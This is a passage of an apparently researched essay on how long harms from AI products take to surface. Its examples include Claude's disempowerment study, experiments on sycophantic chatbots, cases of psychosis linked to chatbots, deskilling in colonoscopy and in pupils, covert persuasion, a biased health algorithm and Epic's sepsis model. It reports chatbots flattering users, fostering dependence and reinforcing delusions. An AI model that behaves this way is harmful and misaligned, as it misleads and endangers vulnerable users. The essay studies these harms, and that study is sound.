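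In the same rated conversations, moderate and severe potential for harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had come out shortly before, but a release alone would not explain a rise that took several months. People also talked more about personal subjects, though the rates rose within those subjects too. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The mix of rated conversations may also have changed. As models make fewer obvious mistakes, people have less reason to press thumbs-down over failed tasks, so emotional conversations may make up a larger share of the ratings. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

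They also tested whether training would amplify the problem. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a disempowering reply, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each, and used a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to pick one reply from larger and larger batches. Picking from larger batches barely changed how likely the chosen reply was to be disempowering. That is better than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would suggest, but training of this kind may not reduce the harm either. The model that graded the replies was erratic, and the prompts were artificial.

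The study has other limits. It covered only Claude's consumer service, whose users differ from those of other services. It analysed each conversation separately, so it could not track users over time. People who rate conversations are unlikely to be typical, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer to the same question, though a randomised experiment can test this.

### Experiments with flattering models

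*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. One of the models was a GPT-4o version from November 2024, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Models were therefore siding with users well before the update that OpenAI withdrew, so rolling back to an older model does not guarantee that sycophancy will go away.

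The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Researchers randomly assigned each person a version that either endorsed or disapproved of the person's behaviour. Those with the endorsing version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Many participants described the flattering version as fair or objective.

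That experiment had no neutral version, so it cannot show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from being told off. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included one. For three weeks, the 1,364 participants in its main trial either discussed personal problems with a chatbot that agreed with them, stayed impartial or challenged them, or used no chatbot. The agreeable chatbot's users felt more understood and found the conversations more helpful than the impartial one's users did, but by the end they were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with real people (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

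That effect is small, and it was one of many outcomes measured. The groups did not differ in how much time they spent with others or in intellectual humility. But ratings of the chatbot could not have revealed the effect, because participants rated the chatbot highly and the loss was in the rest of their lives. The trial needed a comparison group and a question about something other than the product, but it did not need millions of users. The gap was about a fifth of the usual variation between people, and by the formula used for drug trials, reliably detecting a gap that size takes about 400 people per group (16 ÷ 0.2²).

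In a separate test, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels. About 55% chose to continue with the agreeable one, mostly because they felt it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), Jessica Bo and colleagues gave beginners faulty machine-learning programs to repair with an AI assistant. Those with a highly sycophantic assistant relied on it too much and did poorly, because it reinforced their misconceptions. Most users did not notice the sycophancy.

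The best evidence on the other side comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). The study gave 1,500 people decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, either talked to a chatbot or did not, and then decided. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Talking to it made people's decisions less extreme, though most of the 249 researchers surveyed had expected the opposite. It also made people more accurate on questions with a right answer. A version instructed to flatter more lost part of this benefit, but its users were still no more extreme than people who had no chatbot.

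Much of the disagreement arises because the studies made different comparisons. Cheng's participants did worse with a flattering model than with a critical one, while Conlon and Schwardmann's did better with a mildly flattering model than with no help. These findings can both be true, but a company choosing between two versions of its product needs a comparison like Cheng's. The topics also differ. Someone choosing investments has less pride at stake than someone who has quarrelled with a sister, and the chatbot knows facts about investing that the person may not.

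Users do not seem to want ever more flattery either. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-flattering version less useful and less enjoyable. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found that users rated the ordinary GPT-5.4-mini about the same as two versions instructed to be more agreeable. A version told to put accuracy ahead of agreement averaged 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most agreeable version, and satisfaction also fell. The instructions changed the model's manner as well as its honesty, so users may have disliked only the bluntness. Even so, a company that followed the ratings would have little reason to make its model more flattering and would be discouraged from making it more accurate.

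### Developers who felt faster

People also misjudge tools for reasons other than flattery. In the first half of 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested how well programmers judged AI's effect on their speed. Sixteen experienced developers, who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years, supplied 246 real tasks. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI tools. The developers predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when allowed to use AI.

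The participants were skilled people judging their own trade, on work they could time, and they thought the tool had sped them up when it had slowed them down. About two-thirds of them kept using it after the trial. They may have had good reasons, since work can be slower and still less tiring, but a company counting satisfied, returning customers would have concluded that its product saved them time.

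The trial was small, with a margin of error from 2% to 39% longer, and AI tools have improved a great deal since. METR began a larger version in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the original group, and reported on it in February 2026. The returning developers now took an estimated 18% less time with AI and the new recruits 4% less, though both margins of error included no change. METR thought the real gain was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI, and those were likely to be the tasks where it helped most. So the developers' belief that AI sped them up had probably become true. The trial had also become harder to run, because fewer people were willing to work without AI for comparison.

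### Measuring sycophancy directly

AI companies can reply that they no longer depend on user ratings to catch sycophancy. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. These tests can work without user complaints, because an evaluator can state a false opinion and see whether the model agrees, or dispute a correct answer and see whether it gives way. Anthropic reports in its own summary of the disempowerment study that sycophantic behaviour has declined from one generation of its models to the next.

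Outside tests are less encouraging. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend over time. This is reassuring to anyone who feared that competition would make models steadily worse, but it differs from the decline Anthropic reports for its own models. The experiment's messages covered only economic and social decisions, and the companies' tests may cover other things.

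Naveed and Fain's tests of GPT-5.4-mini show how much depends on which test a company runs:

| Test | Told to put accuracy first | No special instructions | Told to agree strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on general-knowledge questions | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% |
| Correct after a user repeatedly pushes a wrong answer | 81.9% | 59.6% | 8.7% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a personal problem | 20.3% | 50.5% | 71.6% |
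| Gives warmer feedback when the user says they like the work | 65.2% | 94.7% | 90.4% |

The three versions looked the same on the general-knowledge questions but differed sharply when a user was insistent. On feedback about a piece of work, the ordinary model was swayed slightly more than the one instructed to agree. A company could therefore reduce one kind of sycophancy, report the improvement truthfully, and leave another kind untouched. The ordinary model's 59.6% also suggests that direct measurement had not yet removed the problem from a model on sale in 2026, even though instructions to judge claims on their merits and hold a position until the user offered new evidence could recover much of the lost accuracy.

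A better score on sycophancy may not mean less harm. Anthropic reports that sycophancy declined over roughly the same period that disempowering potential rose in its rated conversations. Both can be true if people brought more personal problems to a less flattering model, or if the raters changed. Anthropic calls reducing sycophancy necessary but not sufficient, because users often ask the model to make decisions for them and it does. OpenAI graded live traffic without using thumbs ratings and found that encouragement of unhealthy emotional dependence rose about two and a half times between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

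Most tests and safeguards also check one exchange at a time. In most of the cases of reality distortion that Sharma and colleagues examined, the problem grew over the conversation as users sought Claude's agreement and then built on it.

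## Harms that arrive late or are spread thin

A false belief that grows over weeks of conversation with a chatbot may put someone in hospital, where the doctors know nothing about the conversation. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to a British emergency department after a week of cold symptoms, sleeplessness and strange behaviour. She had a slight fever and a racing heart, believed she had special powers, and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. The doctors had good reason to suspect a physical illness and tested for one extensively. Her parents then told them about the chatbot. The parents had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages going back three months, in which the bot's replies suggested that she had supernatural powers.

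If they had not looked at the phone, the hospital would probably have recorded a psychosis of unknown cause, and the company might not have noticed anything. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on chatbots and mental health, describes users who drift towards delusion over days or weeks, and others who lose sleep or withdraw from people although no single message is plainly unsafe. A classifier that scores one reply at a time would not flag these cases.

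### Three years of warnings

ChatGPT went public on 30 November 2022. The number in brackets is the number of months since then.

- March 2023 (4): A Belgian newspaper reported the suicide of a man who had spent weeks discussing climate change with a chatbot on an app called Chai.
- August 2023 (9): The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial warning that chatbots could cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. There were no verified cases yet, so he used imagined ones, according to Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT psychosis?*
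- October 2024 (23): A Florida mother sued Character.AI, which makes role-playing chatbots, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son.
- May and June 2025 (29 and 30): *Rolling Stone* and then the *New York Times* described people whose delusions had grown while they talked to ChatGPT. One of them, a Manhattan accountant, had spent up to 16 hours a day on it.
- July 2025 (32): A journal accepted a second editorial, Østergaard (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions*. Since the first one, users, relatives and journalists had written to him about episodes much like those he had imagined.
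- August 2025 (33): A Californian couple sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son.
- October 2025 (35): OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal planning.
- November 2025 (36): Seven more lawsuits accused ChatGPT of causing psychosis, emotional dependency or suicide, by the count of Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues.
- Late 2025 (about 36): Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, described a woman with no history of psychosis who became delusional while using a chatbot heavily. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* calls this probably the first clinical case in a peer-reviewed journal, and adds that she had several risk factors.

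Detection time depends on which entry counts as the first report. Østergaard's 2023 editorial was a prediction, and the Belgian death and the Florida lawsuit involved other companies' products. Press accounts of delusions linked to ChatGPT itself took about 29 months to appear, and the clinical case report took about three years.

The case report is more comparable to the published reports that Onakpoya and his colleagues used to date drug harms. For drugs launched after 1960, the median time to a first report was four years, and a quarter of the drugs had one within a year. The ChatGPT report therefore came slightly sooner than is typical for a drug, and about as soon as the first report for thalidomide. But Dolan notes that ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months, far more people than take a new drug. If scale sped up the detection of this kind of harm, the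 report should have come much sooner.

An optimist can fairly object that the ChatGPT of 2022 may not have been the harmful product. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center for words related to AI. They found 28 patients whose psychosis had apparently worsened through chatbot use. The chatbot was identified as ChatGPT in 15 cases. Doctors recorded 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model known for flattery, in May 2024. If GPT-4o caused most of the harm, the press took only a year to notice it. But the number of users and doctors' awareness of the problem also grew after May 2024, and Bergson and colleagues say their design cannot establish the cause.

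The other four cases give less support to the optimistic view, because they were in one hospital's notes a year before newspapers noticed the problem. Østergaard had told psychiatrists in 2023 what to look for, much as RotaShield's label had listed bowel blockage. Searching the notes for "ChatGPT" would have taken little work, but his own group did not publish such a search until it had notes through June 2025. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that this search covered nearly 54,000 Danish patients and found 38 whom chatbots appeared to have harmed, most often by strengthening delusions. It also found 32 who used chatbots in ways that might help, for example to understand their symptoms or ease loneliness. Østergaard thinks the 38 are a small part of the true total, though he attributes some of the rise in recorded cases over time to staff learning to record them.

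Newspapers served as the reporting system in the meantime, and they favor tragic cases. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) collected 71 articles, published between September 2025 and January 2026, about 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with complete information on severity, 35 reported a suicide. Most relied on chat logs or screenshots, and only one cited police or medical records. Someone who lost a job or a marriage to a delusion and then recovered would rarely appear in such a collection.

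### What OpenAI's estimates can show

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that, in a given week, 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations that explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between these groups. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* multiplied the first figure by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users to get about 560,000 people. The same calculation gives 1.2 million for suicidal planning or intent. Windows Central described the 560,000 as people turning to the chatbot for mental health help, but the estimate covers anyone who shows the signs, whatever their reason for using ChatGPT.

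Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of these people would have been ill anyway. Roughly 27 in 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million users were typical, about 216,000 of them would have a first episode each year without any chatbot, or about 4,000 a week. Around 1 person in 300 has schizophrenia, nearly five times the share of users in whom OpenAI saw signs of psychosis or mania, though people with schizophrenia may be well in a particular week or may not mention their symptoms to a chatbot. OpenAI's estimate is therefore compatible with ChatGPT causing no psychosis, and also with it causing thousands of cases a year.

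The rate is also hard to measure because, as OpenAI acknowledges, false alarms can outnumber real cases when the signs are this rare. If 0.02% of users had the signs, and the company's system caught 80% of them but also wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 other users, it would flag about 0.07% of all users, more than three times the true rate. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

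The Vanderbilt figure, 0.013%, is the share of mental health patients whose doctors happened to write about a chatbot at some point in more than three years. OpenAI's is the share of all users who showed signs in one week. Bergson and colleagues think their figure "converges" with OpenAI's, but the two could have been equal or a hundredfold apart without either being wrong.

In the Vanderbilt study, 17 of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients who had used AI only for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes. This suggests that people are most vulnerable early in the illness, although doctors may also ask new patients more about their recent habits. The chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases, and to have started them in a previously healthy person in only three.

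Timing does not show the cause either. People who are becoming manic sleep less and talk more, so a week of all-night conversations could be the cause of an episode or its first symptom. In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) asked people about their psychosis risk and AI use at a single point in time, so a link between the two could mean that chatbots raise the risk or that people at risk seek out chatbots. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, concludes that existing reports can suggest how chatbots might reinforce delusions but cannot establish that they do.

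OpenAI acted without waiting for proof, updating GPT-5 in October 2025. It estimates that the update cut the share of replies that fell short of its standards in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. The clinicians who helped it judge the replies agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. Better replies probably help users, but OpenAI did not report whether fewer users became ill.

### Skills that fade when the tool is on

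When people lose a skill because a tool does the work for them, there may be no event to report, whereas a psychotic episode at least produces a patient. The tool's telemetry cannot show the loss either, because the loss appears only when people work without the tool.

In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked for such a loss in colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for small growths called adenomas. Some adenomas turn into cancer, usually over about ten years. At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and from then on the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used it. The team compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 226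 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the system arrived, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) when working without it afterwards. The rate fell by six percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

The study had no comparison clinics without AI, and much else had changed. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed. Even with the AI switched on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before it was introduced. Lost skill would explain that if the AI made up for only half the loss, but a heavier workload or a different mix of patients would explain it just as well. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures.

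If the loss was real, six more patients in every 100 examined without the system went home with an undetected growth. Neither they nor their doctors would know. Any cancers would appear in the 2030s and look like ordinary cases of bowel cancer.

In a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in 2023, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some classes access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics, and gave others only their books and notes. Pupils with an ordinary chat interface did 48% better on the practice problems than those without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without any help. A third group used a version that gave hints, written with teachers' help, instead of answers. They did 127% better than the pupils without AI in practice and about the same in the exam.

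Pupils who had used the ordinary version did not think they had learned less. A company looking at its own data would have seen satisfied pupils solving more problems, and only the exam revealed the loss. The experiment covered one school and a few sessions, with the exam straight after the practice, so it cannot show whether the gap lasts. GPT-4 also got about half the problems wrong, which may have confused some pupils. Later models make far fewer such mistakes, which would remove one source of harm but might make pupils rely on the answers more. The hints version supports the optimists, since a change in design removed most of the loss once someone had measured it.

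Nobody has followed either kind of loss over several years. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026), a review of the safety of AI in healthcare, lists deskilling among the long-term effects that remain poorly quantified.

### What an answer leaves out

Medicine's reporting systems are much better suited to errors of commission (harmful actions, such as recommending the wrong drug) than to errors of omission (failures to do something necessary). This is because a patient can report a reaction to a pill but is unlikely to report that nobody ordered a test.

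Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured errors of commission and omission in the advice of 24 AI systems. They took 100 cases based on real questions that general doctors had sent to specialists, and made ten altered versions of each. They listed 4,249 plausible actions across the cases, and three doctors rated each action from 1 (harmful) to 9 (essential). An error of commission was recommending an action the doctors thought inappropriate, and an error of omission was leaving out one they thought appropriate. An error counted as severe only if all three doctors considered it severe.

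The systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser who recommended nothing, and found potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Every system they tested did better, so a patient who cannot see a specialist may still gain from advice that is often incomplete.

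Suppose someone asks a chatbot about tiredness and gets sound advice on sleep and diet but no suggestion of a blood test. Every sentence is true and the error is an omission, so checking the full conversation log for invented facts would not reveal it. The user doesn't know what a doctor would have added and may rate the answer highly. If the test would have revealed bleeding from a bowel tumour, the diagnosis comes some months late, as many such diagnoses do.

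Wu and colleagues could count omissions because doctors had decided what a good answer should contain. This work is slow and expensive, but it needs no users or reports, and it can find in advance a kind of error that deployment would probably never reveal. But the automatic grader was strict and often marked an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might not expect a consultant to spell out. The systems also answered in one turn, whereas a real user can ask another question. The study measured potential harm, and no patient acted on the advice.

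Doctors leave things out too. In a randomised part of the study, 101 American doctors wrote plans for some of the same cases. They did better with access to GPT-5.4 but often left out appropriate steps it had suggested.

Harmful advice may also do less damage than its frequency suggests, because someone may catch it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe an AI adviser in 16 Kenyan clinics, where reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 visits. Of these, 67 ended up in the final notes. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed within 14 days, and no serious harm attributed to the adviser. That is reassuring about quick harms, but the harm from a missed test for a slow disease would not show up in 14 days.

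### When a feared harm does not appear

Fears about political persuasion have been better tested. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found in nearly 19,000 conversations that AI systems changed people's minds more than champion debaters did. The systems were also almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to charity. In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the persuasive effect remained after a month. A chatbot with a slight slant might therefore shift the opinions of millions of people without anyone noticing.

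In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested that fear. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (the usual spread between people), or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

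The researchers conclude that experiments which assign people to a persuasive conversation probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot cannot force anyone to have one. A well-meaning company's accidental slant should have even less effect than deliberate persuasion. But the result is weak evidence about delusions, because most people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, whereas someone who believes that the government is watching them may bring it up every night.

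The questionnaire registered a 21-point change in the group that had the open conversation, so it could have registered a large effect from the covert arguments too. Without that group, the finding would be much less convincing, because the questionnaire might have been too crude to register any change of mind.

It was less able to rule out a small shift. Reliably detecting a shift of 0.034 standard deviations takes about 14,000 people per group by the earlier formula (16 ÷ 0.034²), and each group had about 1,050 if they were equal in size. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would reduce the number needed, but probably not to 1,050. A one-point shift matters little to any one person, but among 100 million users it would be a million people. If a chatbot argued against everyone's existing view, though, it would push people in opposite directions and much of the effect would cancel out.

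Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that every campaign and intelligence agency can now use these systems, so their effects should be visible outside experiments, and he finds no evidence of them. This counts against a huge effect, but much less against a one-point shift, which would be hard to distinguish from everything else that moves an election.

To show that a diffuse harm is absent, researchers have to set a threshold beforehand for the smallest effect that would matter, then show that the margin of error excludes it. This is a stricter test than finding no significant difference. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) applied it to persuasion. Models told to argue for a side had a large effect on people's opinions. Ordinary, informative conversations had no detectable effect, and the margin of error excluded the threshold set in advance.

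The same test for psychosis would have to be far larger, because first episodes are rare and the test would need to rule out even a small increase. A 10% rise among 800 million users would mean about 21,600 extra first episodes a year, which few people would call negligible. Ruling out a rise of that size would take roughly 6 million person-years of medical records for users and as many for similar people who did not use chatbots. The Danish and Vanderbilt searches together covered about 270,000 patients, all already receiving mental health care, and neither followed a group of non-users.

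## Getting evidence from outside the company

To find out whether chatbots cause psychosis, researchers need medical records, which the companies that make chatbots don't have. With many other AI products too, the developer's logs usually end when the system gives its answer, and what happened next is recorded by a hospital, a bank or an employer, if at all. Someone outside the company has to match the logs with those records, so how soon an error is found depends on who can get both.

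### Testing people and testing algorithms

Some researchers think outsiders can check a machine more easily than a person. In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, Mullainathan (2019) argued this by comparing two of his own studies of racial bias.

In the first, from 2004, Mullainathan and the economist Marianne Bertrand answered real job advertisements with fictitious résumés, half of which were randomly given distinctively Black names. For months, they collected advertisements every day, faxed applications and waited for employers to call the voicemail numbers they had set up. Résumés with white names received 50% more calls. But that was an average across employers, so it did not show that any one firm was at fault. Mullainathan also saw no easy remedy, since training people to overcome unconscious bias seems to have a modest effect at best.

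In the second study, Mullainathan and three colleagues audited a computer program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. He called this work "technical and rote". The team compared the program's output for thousands of patients with the patients' actual health, found a large bias, traced its cause and built a prototype that would fix it. He explains that people invent reasons for their decisions afterwards, whereas a researcher can give a program any case and record what it does. Once someone has found the fault, engineers can update the program, but changing how a hiring manager makes decisions is much harder.

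Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2019) make the argument at greater length in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*. They accept that nobody can tell what a complex program will do by reading its code, but argue that an investigator can examine it in ways that are impossible with a human decision-maker. The investigator can run the program, change one fact about an applicant, and run it again. The investigator can also examine the data the program learned from and the outcome its designers told it to predict.

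Both works attach the condition that companies store the data and design choices and let investigators see them. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without rules requiring this, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Mullainathan wanted a well-funded regulator with trained auditors and wrote that the United States had no such system.

### How long the health algorithm ran

The audit in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, is a good test of the argument. It examined a program that gave each patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for a scheme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments, and doctors were asked to consider anyone above the 55th for it. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year.

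The team grouped patients by score and compared the health of Black and white patients in each group. If the score had measured need fairly, patients with the same score would have been equally sick, whatever their race. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Removing this gap in health between patients with the same score would have raised the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

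The problem arose because the designers had the program predict each patient's medical costs as a stand-in for sickness. By some measures it predicted costs well, but the American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, so the program gave Black patients lower scores than their illnesses warranted.

The résumé method would not have found this bias, because the program did not use race as an input and changing a patient's race would not have changed the score. The team found the bias only by comparing the scores with the patients' later health. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest examining what the designers told the program to predict. That might have exposed the problem much sooner, since someone could have asked whether cost was a fair measure of need.

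The audit covered scores from 2013 to 2015, and the paper appeared in October 2019. Detection therefore took at least about six years, longer than the four-year median for drugs launched after 1960. The analysis was routine for anyone who had the data, but Obermeyer and colleagues describe their access as rare because companies usually keep such programs secret. They got the scores, inputs and outcomes by working with one hospital, and they contacted the manufacturer only after they had finished. Mullainathan and Bertrand, by contrast, had not needed permission to send résumés for their study.

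The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own data and got the same result. That data covered 3.7 million patients, about 75 times as many as the researchers had. The evidence was already there, but the extra data had not helped because the company had not compared patients by race and health.

The doctors did not make up for the bias either. About 19.2% of the patients who joined the scheme were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if doctors had picked patients at random from each band of scores, and 26.9% if they had picked those with the most predicted illnesses in each band.

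The repair was faster but incomplete. The team and the manufacturer kept the program's design and changed only what it predicted, from cost alone to a mixture of cost and health. By the manufacturer's measure, Black patients had had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The new version cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

That was a trial, however, and when the paper came out the improvement was still a goal for "a future round of algorithm development". Mullainathan reports that the team also offered health systems free help building an unbiased replacement, and that many accepted. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identified the seller as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* reports that two New York state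 departments opened an investigation. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news about AI failures, the departments told Optum to stop using the program or produce evidence against the study.

Mullainathan's claim therefore holds once an outsider has the records, but it leaves out the years before that and the time it takes to replace the old program with a corrected one in every hospital.

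### The sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes record-keeping software for hospitals, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model.

Three years later, researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an area under the curve of 0.63, while Epic's own figures had ranged from 0.76 to 0.83. This measure is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who does not. Random guessing would get 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1.

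Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic's sepsis model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis in practice. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later study of two emergency departments in Houston, cites a finding that only 12% of the model's alarms were correct.

Epic disputed the study. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis differently, using billing codes alone. He thought that definition too imprecise to matter to patients. The health algorithm had gone wrong in a similar way, by using money spent as a measure of illness. In both cases the developer could report good results on its own measure.

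Michigan's poor result fits the wider evidence. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of the model, covering 922,754 people, and got a score of 0.65. Results varied so much between hospitals that a good score at one is weak evidence of how the model will perform at another.

Epic released a second version in 2022. The first version used antibiotics as a predictor, so it could score well by flagging patients whom a doctor had already begun to treat. The second version addressed this problem, and each hospital could adjust it to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems. At each site, the new model raised the alarms while the old one ran silently, so both scored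 the same patients.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve, range across the four sites | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of alarms that were right, when set to catch 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version was better at every site, though most of its alarms were still false. But Epic told the researchers that in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study and three years after the second version came out, 95 health care organisations were using it and more than 100 were still using the first.

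Detection took about three years, and correction was still unfinished four years later. Hospitals don't get the new version automatically, as a chatbot's users do. Each one decides when to switch and has to fit the new model to its own records first. Detection depended on a university hospital that had the alarms, the patients' records and staff with time to compare them. Most hospitals probably lack at least the staff time.

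### AI devices under one regulator

Two cases can't show what usually happens. The FDA offers a better comparison because it oversees AI medical devices and ordinary ones under the same rules. Most AI devices analyse medical images. Nearly all AI devices reached the market through a route called 510(k), in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without testing it on patients.

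The FDA uses "recall" both when a company withdraws a product and when it corrects one already in use. The correction may be as simple as a software update.

Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, listed all 903 AI devices the FDA had authorised by the end of August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them, or 4.8%. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed the same 903 devices and found that the median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days.

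That is much faster than the ten years a harmful drug typically stays on sale, but a recall is a milder step than withdrawing a drug. The figure is also biased downwards, because most AI devices are recent and their late recalls haven't happened yet.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) used a slightly later list of 950 devices and counted recalls rather than recalled devices. It found 182 recalls of 60 devices. 79 of the recalls (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices.

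This difference may also be partly because AI devices are newer. But Lee and colleagues also estimated the risk in a way that accounts for how long each device had been on sale. They estimated that 3.4% of AI devices had a first recall in their first year, another 3.1% in the next two years, and 1.7% in the two years after that. The yearly risk therefore roughly halved after the first year and roughly halved again after the third, so the early peak is real, at least for AI devices.

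Correction was less impressive. When the study ended in November 2024, 108 of the 182 recalls (59%) were still open, including 20 that had been open for more than three years. Many hospitals covered by an open recall may already have the fix, but the regulator has not yet agreed that the correction is complete.

### Quick discovery or poor products?

AI devices could be recalled early because their makers notice faults early, or because companies sell them before they are ready. Recall dates alone can't show which explanation is right, since a product with more faults will also reveal its first one sooner.

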